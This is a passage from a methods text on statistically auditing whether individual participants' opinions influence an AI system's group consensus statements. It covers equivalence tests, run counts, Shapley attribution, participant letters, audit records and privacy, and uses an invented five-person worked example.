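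Rewording has two weaknesses as a basis for the threshold. Yang and colleagues matched the number of words changed because they expected larger edits to change the output more, but no paraphrase matches the deletion of a whole paragraph. More seriously, a system that is very sensitive to wording would get a high threshold, and its operator could then dismiss large effects as unimportant. It makes more sense to base the threshold on people's judgments of the smallest change that matters and use rewording as an additional check. If rewording an opinion changes the statement as much as removing it does, the auditor should not attribute the effect of removal to the opinion's content.

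*Testing for LLM response differences* builds the rewordings into the null hypothesis. In its experiment, this took about 20 million yes-or-no answers, 100 hours on one processor and $200. Consensus statements are much longer than yes-or-no answers, so an auditor will usually have to use only a few rewordings.

### Equivalence tests and three verdicts

To claim that nothing important changed, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which usually consists of two one-sided tests. If Δ is the removal effect and δ the smallest change that matters, their null hypotheses are

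Δ ≤ −δ  and  Δ ≥ +δ

If both tests reject, only effects between −δ and +δ remain. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The pair of tests needs no correction for multiple testing, as *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains. The auditor claims equivalence only if both tests reject, and the chance that both reject wrongly cannot exceed the chance that one of them does. Claims about several participants still need a correction, and for five people Bonferroni replaces the 90% interval with a 98% one.

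*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses the test to compare people's ratings of two models that adjust sound settings. The smallest difference that mattered was 0.25 on a 5-point scale. The average difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, below the 0.25 threshold. The interval also excludes zero, so the difference is probably real but too small to matter.

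An auditor can combine the two kinds of test into three verdicts:

- **No change that matters:** the equivalence test succeeds, whether or not the ordinary test is significant.
- **Changed:** the equivalence test fails and the ordinary test finds a difference.
- **Undetermined:** neither test succeeds.

The next table shows invented results for one participant, with 0.05 as the smallest change that matters and a standard deviation of 0.10.

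| Runs per arm | Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.08 | 0.045 to 0.115 | 0.051 to 0.109 | Changed |
| 63 | 0.01 | −0.025 to 0.045 | −0.019 to 0.039 | No change that matters |
| 63 | 0.03 | −0.005 to 0.065 | 0.001 to 0.059 | Undetermined |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.011 to 0.029 | 0.013 to 0.027 | No change that matters |

The equivalence test must take priority for the last row to be classified correctly. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) applies it only after an ordinary test has found no significant difference. In a consensus audit, that order would label the tiny effect in the last row "changed". A verdict of "changed" also doesn't prove that the effect is larger than 0.05 unless the whole interval lies beyond 0.05, so the auditor should always report the interval with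 the verdict.

Showing equivalence takes more runs than people tend to expect. With 20 runs per arm, the 90% interval extends 0.053 on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to fit within the limits, so an auditor cannot reach the verdict "no change that matters" whatever the results. For an 80% chance of reaching that verdict, she needs 69 runs per arm if the true effect is zero and 198 if it is 0.025.

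The verdict also depends on the threshold, which is the smallest difference that matters. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a threshold of 0.02, and all ten pairs were equivalent at 0.03. An auditor who sets the threshold after seeing the intervals can often determine the verdict.

### The burden of proof

A participant wrongly told that the system ignored her may stop taking part, or may persuade others that the process is a sham. The mistake also leaves the operator accused of building a system that discards people's views. A false finding of influence may lead the group to conclude that one member steered the statement and to reject a text that fairly represented them.

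When an audit has too few runs, its result depends heavily on the null hypothesis. An ordinary test assumes no effect, so a small audit tends not to find influence. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and a small audit cannot rule that out for any participant. If participants were said to have influence only when a test proved it, an operator could avoid that finding for anyone by doing fewer runs.

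A reasonable rule is that anyone who makes a claim should pass the test that assumes the claim is false. An operator who says a participant's opinion changed the statement needs a significant difference. A critic who says the system ignored that participant needs a successful equivalence test, and so does an operator who says no single participant can swing the result. An "undetermined" result supports none of these claims.

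It is fair to expect the operator to pay for enough runs to reach a verdict, even when the participant made the disputed claim. The operator has the system, the records and the budget, while a participant usually cannot regenerate even one statement.

### Why significant effects are overestimated

If the auditor reports an effect because it was significant, her estimate of it will usually be too large. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 and she does 20 runs per arm. The standard error is 0.032, so an estimate must exceed about 0.062 to be significant at the 5% level. Every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore larger than the true effect, and the average of these estimates is about 0.083. With 63 runs per arm, the average is 0.056, which is much closer to the true effect.

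Correcting for many tests inflates the significant estimates further. At the 1% level with 20 runs per arm, the average significant estimate is 0.098, nearly twice the true effect. The stricter level reduces false findings, but only unusually large estimates pass it.

The same selection occurs when the organisers single out the participant with the largest score. The remedy is to generate new runs in both arms for that participant and report the estimate from those runs alone. The auditor should also report the estimates for everyone she tested, since the full set has not been selected in this way.

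### The cost of testing fifty people

One person's effect may shrink as the group grows. If the statement behaves like an average of the opinions, each of N people moves it by an amount proportional to 1/N. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the number of runs needed per arm is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so it grows with N². There are also N removal arms, so the total number of runs grows roughly with N³.

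Suppose each person in a group of five has an effect of 0.05, which takes 63 runs per arm to detect. In a group of fifty, the effect would be 0.005, and the auditor would need about 6,300 runs per arm, or 320,000 in all, without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction raises these figures to about 13,700 and 700,000. A larger shared baseline would reduce the uncorrected total to about 205,000.

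Each run also takes more computation, because the prompt contains fifty opinions and the reward model predicts fifty people's scores for each draft. At 16 drafts per run, the 320,000 runs would require about 250 million predictions.

The cube depends on two assumptions. One is that influence shrinks roughly as 1/N for every participant. In a simulated election, most votes may change nothing, while a single vote can change the winner when the count is nearly tied, so individual effects could be much smaller or larger than 1/N.

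The other is that an effect of 0.005 is worth finding. If people would not notice a change below 0.05, the auditor can keep that threshold and use 63 runs per arm, or about 3,200 in all. She would then probably find that no single person changes the statement noticeably, as one would expect in a large group. To distinguish a participant with a fair share of influence from one with none, she would need the larger audit, which can detect an effect of 0.005.

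### Removing clusters or testing a sample

Removing ten people with similar opinions should have about ten times the effect of removing one. If fifty participants fall into five such clusters, each cluster's effect is again about 0.05, and six arms of 63 runs each make 378 runs in total. Correcting for five tests raises the total to 564.

Removing a cluster tests the effect of a shared view, so the auditor can tell a participant that people who think as she does changed the statement, but not that she changed it herself. The auditor should form the clusters before generating any statements and check them by reading, because embeddings may group opposite opinions on the same topic. Removing ten people also shortens the prompt by a fifth, which could itself change the statement, so the auditor should compare the effect of removing each cluster with that of removing ten people at random.

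Testing a random sample of participants saves less. Testing ten of the fifty still takes about 6,300 runs per arm, or 69,000 in all. Even if the audit showed without error that all ten had influence, then at 95% confidence up to 11 of the fifty could have none.

Testing the average effect across all fifty participants takes far fewer runs. The auditor measures how far each removal moves the statement away from the removed person's own side, then averages the results. This takes about 6,300 removal runs in total, roughly 126 per person, and the same number of full-input runs for comparison, or 12,600 runs instead of 320,000. Like the 2022 exclusion experiment, this tests whether the system responds to opinions in general, so it could easily miss one ignored person.

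### Asking the model to ignore an opinion

An auditor could leave an opinion in the prompt and tell the model to disregard it, instead of removing it. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for debates between AI agents, under the name IntrospecLOO. The agents are language models that answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. True leave-one-out repeats the whole debate without one agent, while IntrospecLOO adds one round at the end in which the others have to rethink the question, "disregarding the response from" that agent. The number of tokens needed to test each agent then grows with the number of agents, N, instead of with N² times the number of rounds.

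Cui and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short biographies, with groups of three to five agents. Most agents ran on GPT-3.5, but in the main tests at least one ran on a weaker model. When the researchers left out a strong agent, the two methods' estimates of its effect on accuracy differed by only 0.92 percentage points on average. Individual differences were much larger, with limits of agreement from −7.15 to 9.00 points. In one mathematics test with three agents, the group's accuracy was 76.1%. It fell to 75.7% when the debate ran without a strong agent, but rose to 81.1% when the other agents were told to ignore it.

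The paper treats the data points' falling within the limits of agreement as a sign of consistency. But those limits are the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the same data points, so about 95% of them would normally fall inside however badly the methods agreed. An error of several points may be tolerable for finding a weak agent, but it is too large for telling a participant about an effect of a few points.

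Models may also be unable to ignore text on request. *Unable to Forget* (2025) asked models to report the latest of many successive values. Telling them to forget the earlier ones did not significantly improve accuracy, and their errors clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. An instruction to ignore one participant might similarly draw the model's attention to her, and the auditor could not separate that effect from her influence.

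The method would save little compute in a consensus audit anyway, because a removal run is a single pass without debate rounds, and a run with an added instruction takes about as much compute. The run with the added instruction would take less only if the auditor skipped the drafts and the simulated election, but she would then be measuring a different system.

### When two people say the same thing

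More runs cannot reveal the influence of participants who duplicate each other. Suppose two of five people propose a trial of voting at 16, and either proposal alone is enough for 60% of statements to recommend it. With neither proposal, only 10% do. Removing either person leaves the share at 60%, so each has a removal effect of zero, although together they raise the share by 50 percentage points. More runs only make the estimate of zero more precise. An equivalence test will correctly return "no change that matters" for both people, but an organiser would be wrong to tell either of them that the system ignored them.

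Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an extreme case with AI agents that answer medical questions. Three agents give the same perfect answer, and any one of them alone would earn the full 14 points. Leave-one-out therefore gives each agent 14 − 14 = 0, while the Shapley value gives each one 14/3.

They also analysed a version in which every agent had an identical clone, and compared several methods with Shapley values computed from all subsets of agents. Leave-one-out had a rank correlation of 0 with the Shapley values and a total error of 21.18 points. Asking a language model to divide the credit directly gave a correlation of 0.479 and an error of 12.90 points. The paper's own method, in which a model traces each scored point in one finished run to the agents behind it, had a correlation of 0.814 and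 an error of 6.61 points.

The zero results from the cloning, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Leave-one-out also did poorly with four agents and no clones, where the correlation was 0.443. Sampling noise was not the main cause, since all the models ran at temperature zero. Even so, repeated judgements disagreed on 5.34% of the scoring criteria for the full group's answer and on 22.33% for at least one subset, and Jiang and colleagues excluded those criteria.

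Participants' paragraphs are likely to overlap in part, especially when AI helps to write them, though they are rarely identical. On *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users, opinions within a deliberation had an average cosine similarity of 0.745 when the representatives wrote them on their own and 0.649 when they were based on an interview with the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words. An auditor should therefore first read the opinions for overlap and plan to remove similar ones together as well as one at a time.

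Shapley values would divide the credit in the voting example between the two supporters of the trial. If the other three people are always present, each supporter adds 50 points when she joins before the other supporter and nothing when she joins after. Her value is the average, 25 points, and the two values add up to the full 50. This value is her share of the credit, though, and doesn't measure the effect of removing only her, which is still zero.

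For a full Shapley calculation with five participants, the auditor has to generate statements from all 32 subsets, but she needs fewer runs of each because every Shapley value draws on all the subsets, so much of the noise averages out. If the variance is the same everywhere, seven runs per subset (224 in total) give slightly better precision than leave-one-out does with 63 runs per arm (378 in total). The small subsets are the weak point, because the system may never have been designed to write a "consensus" of one person's opinion, or of none, yet such a statement carries as much weight in the average as the full group's does.

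Fifty participants have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so the auditor would have to sample. She can put the participants in a random order, add them one at a time, and generate a statement after each addition. Each order takes 51 runs and gives one noisy difference per person. Matching the precision of 6,300 runs per arm would take at least 6,300 orders, which is again about 320,000 runs. It would take more if a person's effect depends on who has already joined.

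Naudot and colleagues describe an approximation that needs less computation. It moves a small window along the list of inputs, trying every subset of the inputs inside the window and always including those outside it. With fifty participants and a window of three, this takes at most 384 sets of opinions. But if two people with the same opinion are far apart in the list, they never share a window. One of them is then always present when the auditor removes the other, so both get zero again.

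## A worked audit of a five-person group and how to report it

The group in this example and all its figures are invented. Five people, A to E, have written opinions on whether to lower the voting age to 16. A, who supports the change, has asked whether her paragraph made any difference, and the organisers decide to test all five participants so that everyone gets an answer. The auditor reads the opinions first, because removing one person at a time can mislead when two people have written the same thing, and finds that no two make the same case.

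The auditor writes and dates a plan before generating any statement that will count. She will answer the distribution question, not the published-statement question. Her main measure is a statement's support for voting at 16, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). She sets 0.05 as the smallest change that matters and will apply Holm's correction to the five tests at the 5% level. A pilot gives a standard deviation of 0.10, so she plans 153 full-input runs and 68 removal runs per participant, as calculated earlier.

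### Results and verdicts

The full-input statements average 0.60. With a standard deviation of 0.10 in every arm, the standard error of each comparison is

0.10 × √(1/153 + 1/68) = 0.0146

The table shows how the average changes when the auditor removes each opinion in turn. A negative change means the opinion had been raising support for voting at 16. The z-value is the change divided by its standard error.

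| Removed | Average | Change | z | p-value | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.540 | −0.060 | −4.1 | 0.00004 | −0.084 to −0.036 | Changed |
| B | 0.590 | −0.010 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.034 to 0.014 | No change that matters |
| C | 0.635 | 0.035 | 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.011 to 0.059 | Undetermined |
| D | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.73 | −0.019 to 0.029 | No change that matters |
| E | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.024 to 0.024 | No change that matters |

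A's result is significant under every correction, but C's depends on which one the auditor uses. His p-value of 0.016 is significant without a correction and under Benjamini-Hochberg, where the limit for the second smallest of five p-values is 0.020. It is not significant under Bonferroni (limit 0.010) or Holm (0.0125). The plan named Holm's method, so the auditor cannot claim a difference for C. She cannot claim equivalence either, because his 90% interval extends to 0.059. If she had planned to use Benjamini-Hochberg, his verdict would have been "changed" with the same statements.

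The intervals for B, D and E all lie between −0.05 and 0.05. The corrected 98% intervals, which extend 0.034 on either side of the estimate, also stay within those limits. B's comes closest to a limit, running from −0.044 to 0.024.

A's opinion changed the statements, but the auditor cannot show that it changed them by more than 0.05. The estimate of 0.060 is 0.7 standard errors above that threshold, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.25. If the true effect is 0.060, she would need about 1,240 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 0.05.

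C may want a firmer answer. If his true effect is 0.035, about 130 fresh runs per arm would have an 80% chance of showing that it is not zero, and about 550 per arm would have the same chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.05. He could get the verdict "changed" from the smaller follow-up and "no change that matters" from the larger one, and both would be correct. The organisers should decide which claim to test before they pay for the runs.

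These calculations assume that removing an opinion leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends Welch's t-test whenever the two arms have different numbers of observations, because it drops that assumption. Welch's test replaces the standard error above with √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the measured standard deviations of the two arms. If the statements without C's opinion had a standard deviation of 0.13, his standard error would be 0.0177 and his p-value about 0.05, so his result would no longer pass even Benjamini-Hochberg.

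### What a single rerun would have shown

If an organiser compares one full-input run with one removal run, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.141, more than twice the size of A's effect. The figures below assume that the scores are normally distributed and that the changes in the table are the true changes.

The single comparison would show A's effect with the wrong sign about 34% of the time, and the organiser would then tell a supporter of voting at 16 that her opinion had made the statement less favourable to it. The comparison would show a gap of at least 0.05 about 75% of the time for A and about 72% of the time for E, who has no effect in this example, so a gap of that size hardly helps to tell the two apart. If the organiser used a separate full-input run for each of them, E would appear more influential than A in 47% of audits.

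Removing E changes nothing, so comparing runs on the same input would also give 72%. The organiser could have found the problem by running the system a few more times with all five opinions.

Reporting only large gaps does not solve the problem. Suppose the organiser knows the standard deviation and reports a gap only if it is significant at the 5% level, which here means at least 0.277. A's comparison would reach that threshold about 7% of the time. The average reported gap would be 0.34, more than five times her true effect, and about one in eight reported gaps would have the wrong sign. *Beyond Power Calculations*, in which Gelman and Carlin introduced the terms Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors, recommends calculating both when designing a study.

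*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that these calculations are useful for designing studies or interpreting their results. It favours testing against a minimum effect, as the auditor did when she compared A's result with 0.05. That test is the better basis for a claim about A. The error rates still help explain to organisers why they should pay for more than one rerun.

### What to tell A, B and C

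Medical reviewers also have to put an effect and its uncertainty into one plain sentence. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, suggests standard wordings, listed in *There is life beyond the statistical significance*. They combine the size of an effect with the certainty of the evidence, as graded under the widely used GRADE system. For example, reviewers write that a treatment "results in little to no difference" when the effect is unimportant and certainty is high, and they add "probably" when certainty is moderate. The version in *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization* uses "may" for low certainty and "uncertain whether" for very low certainty.

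The auditor can adapt these wordings for the participants:

| Participant | Sentence in the letter |
|---|---|
| A | Your opinion made the system's statements more favourable to voting at 16, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, although anything from 2 to 10 points would fit our results. |
| B | Your opinion made little or no difference to how strongly the statements supported voting at 16: any effect was smaller than 5 points out of 100, which we had decided in advance was the smallest change that mattered. |
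| C | We could not tell whether your opinion affected how strongly the statements supported voting at 16: it may have lowered their support by up to 7 points out of 100, or it may have made no difference. |

D and E receive the same sentence as B. The ranges for A and C come from 99% intervals, which match a Bonferroni correction for five people. C's uncorrected 95% interval excludes zero, so quoting it would contradict the statement that the auditor could not tell.

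Every letter should add that the result describes what the system tends to write over many runs, and that the audit cannot show whether the group's one published statement would have been different without the recipient's opinion. Each sentence also names what the auditor measured, because an opinion can affect parts of a statement that the auditor did not measure. B's letter must not tell her that the system ignored her.

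It is safer to report effects in points than in percentages. A's effect of 0.06, or six points out of 100, is a tenth of the average score, but if the letter said that she had raised support by 10%, she might think it meant ten points. In *Perioperative oxygen therapy*, a review of oxygen treatment around surgery, an 18% relative reduction in infections means seven fewer per 1,000 patients if 40 would otherwise have had one, and 72 fewer if 400 would. Even six points may be hard to picture, so the auditor could enclose two spare statements whose scores differ by about that much.

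Besides random error, GRADE certainty depends on the risk of bias and on how directly the evidence answers the question, and more runs improve neither. If the auditor never checked how the scorer handles paraphrases and negations, she should write "probably" even in A's letter, however small the p-value is.

A letter with a single confidence score would be harder to understand. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a system that traces each clause of a group statement to the opinions behind it. It would tell participants, for example, that two contributions probably influenced a clause, with "confidence 0.78 ± 0.09". That score combines how similar the texts are with what happens when the system regenerates the clause without a contribution. A participant could easily read 0.78 as the size of her influence, or as the chance that she had any. Any audit letter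 could borrow the proposal's process for challenging the result, which has a target of four hours for a review.

### The audit record

A second auditor should be able to check the calculations and repeat the experiment. For this audit she needs:

- the plan, with its thresholds and method of correction, the date on which the first auditor fixed it, and any later changes
- the model version and provider, the temperature and top-p, the number of candidates and the voting rule
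- the full prompts for writing statements and for predicting endorsement, with the order of the opinions in each run
- all 493 final statements with their seeds, drafts and predicted scores, and a list of failed runs
- the scorer's model version and instructions, every score it gave, and the results of any tests on paraphrases and negations
- the code for the analysis, including the seed for any random shuffles

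She first recalculates the results from the saved statements and scores, which should give exactly the same table. She can do this even after the provider has withdrawn the model. She then runs the system again with new seeds. Each of her new estimates should fall within 0.04 of the first auditor's about 95% of the time. If C's true effect is 0.035, it would be significant under Holm's method in a little under half of such repetitions, so a different verdict for C would not mean that either auditor had made a mistake.

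Proposals for documenting deliberation cover parts of this record. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for groups that deliberate about AI systems, calls for terms of reference, a log of arguments and a charter that sets evidence standards and fallback procedures. An audit plan needs fallback procedures too, for example in case the provider changes the model after 40 of the 68 blocks. The log in Zaghouani's proposal stores each contribution with a time and an anonymised identifier, along with the candidate statements and the records of human review. It is a good record of what people wrote and decided, but its listed fields omit the model version, sampling settings and seeds, so nobody could repeat the runs from them alone.

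*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) makes the more demanding proposal that courts using AI should record the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and its intermediate steps, so that the opposing party and appeal courts can examine them. A participant who disputes an audit is in a similar position to the opposing party, because the operator holds all the evidence.

The record should also describe the auditor. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems for how fully each described its context, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (comprehensively). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources and 0.15 for matters such as how they were chosen and paid. The report on the voting-age audit should disclose whether the operator paid the auditor and whether she ran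 the system herself or received the statements from the operator. If the operator generated them, he could have left out inconvenient runs.

The checklist from Staufer and colleagues also includes an item on which changes would make an evaluation obsolete. For this audit, the report should list a new model version, a different prompt and a different number of candidates. After any of these changes, the results would still describe the system that wrote the group's statement, but not its replacement.

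Confidential prompts can hinder an audit. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), most developers keep their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's text) confidential, although some have begun to publish them. An operator who will not publish the prompt can show it to the second auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The operator can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prompt's text, when the audit begins, so that anyone who sees the prompt later can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the same.

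The legibility questions in the system card developed by Ovadya and colleagues cover how far outsiders can access, understand and verify the process, its execution, the decisions and the reasons behind them. No single document is likely to make all of this possible. Few participants will read 493 statements, and a one-page summary cannot be verified without them. The organisers need to provide a summary for the group and the full record for a second auditor.

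### Privacy of the removed opinions

In this kind of consensus system, participants deal only with the AI mediator. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may then be more open about their true feelings, partly because nobody has to know who holds which view. An audit can undo this protection, because anyone who sees the results table can infer that A favoured voting at 16 and may guess that C opposed it. Replacing names with letters helps little in a group of five, since each member knows her own result and can often work out the others.

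The statements can reveal even more. If most full-input statements recommend civics teaching first and none of those generated without B's opinion do, a reader can infer what B wrote. The organisers should therefore send individual results privately and give the labelled statements only to a second auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. They can publish the method, the standard error and the number of people with each verdict.

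Zaghouani recommends tiered consent, in which participants choose who may see what, and differential privacy for aggregate statistics. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that leaving out any one person would barely change the probability of any given result. It works for an average over many groups, but it cannot protect an individual result in an audit, because the difference one person makes is what the auditor is trying to measure.

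Another of his safeguards is to keep as little data as possible after the deliberation. This conflicts with keeping an audit record, since nobody can repeat the full-input runs without A's paragraph. One compromise is to keep the opinions in restricted storage until a published deadline for complaints, then delete them and keep the scores. The statements need the same protection as the opinions for as long as the organisers keep them.

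Everyone in the group needs to consent to an audit, even when only one person complains, because auditing A's influence means sending the paragraphs of B, C, D and E through the model hundreds of times, possibly on another company's servers. The consent form should cover this before the deliberation begins, because if C refused permission afterwards, the auditor could not regenerate the group's statement. An auditor can practise the procedure first on the opinions from the 2024 Habermas Machine study, which are public.

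### Warning signs in someone else's audit

A reader can often find serious problems in an audit without access to the system. The table lists common ones and what to request.

| Warning sign | What may have happened | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun | Chance produced the whole difference | Repeated runs in both arms |
| One seed | All the repetitions are copies of a single draw | Results for a list of seeds fixed in advance |
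| No same-input comparison | Nobody measured how much statements differ with every opinion included | The full-input statements and their scores |
| A measure chosen afterwards | The auditor picked the most striking of several results | The dated plan and the results for every measure |
| A ranking without intervals | The order is mostly chance | An interval for each person and for the gaps between people |
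| "No influence" after a non-significant test | The audit was too small to find an effect | The smallest change that matters and an equivalence test |

In the voting-age audit, the members ranked by size of effect are A, C, B, D, E. But the averages for B, D and E differ by at most 0.015, which is less than the standard error of a difference between two removal arms (0.017), so their order could be due to chance and is not a sound basis for reporting E as the least influential member.

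The worked example in Zaghouani's proposal shows how easily a single score can be mistaken for proof. A participant in a deliberation on urban transport complains that a clause overlooks wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the system "confirms causal influence (score 0.72)" by regeneration. The example gives no number of reruns and no score for regenerating the clause with every contribution included. An operator who copied this format would produce a report with two of the warning signs in the table, although the example is not evidence of a faulty audit, since the system it describes had not yet been built.

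*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines how language models score political statements, with five runs per statement. The paper reports that its results varied widely between runs and that none of its main differences was significant at two standard errors, yet it describes the results as establishing the direction and approximate size of the effects. A difference smaller than two standard errors does not establish a direction, because its 95% interval includes both positive and negative effects. An auditor with five runs per arm should also leave the direction open when a difference is this small.

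Researchers in other fields often treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test. He recommends equivalence testing, but one of his suggestions would be risky in an audit. When researchers have no better way to choose the smallest effect that matters, he proposes using the smallest effect they have enough data to detect. With five runs per arm and a standard deviation of 0.10, that would be nearly 0.19, more than three times A's effect. An operator who did very few runs could then dismiss almost any participant's influence as too small to matter, so a threshold that is wider because the audit was small is another warning sign.
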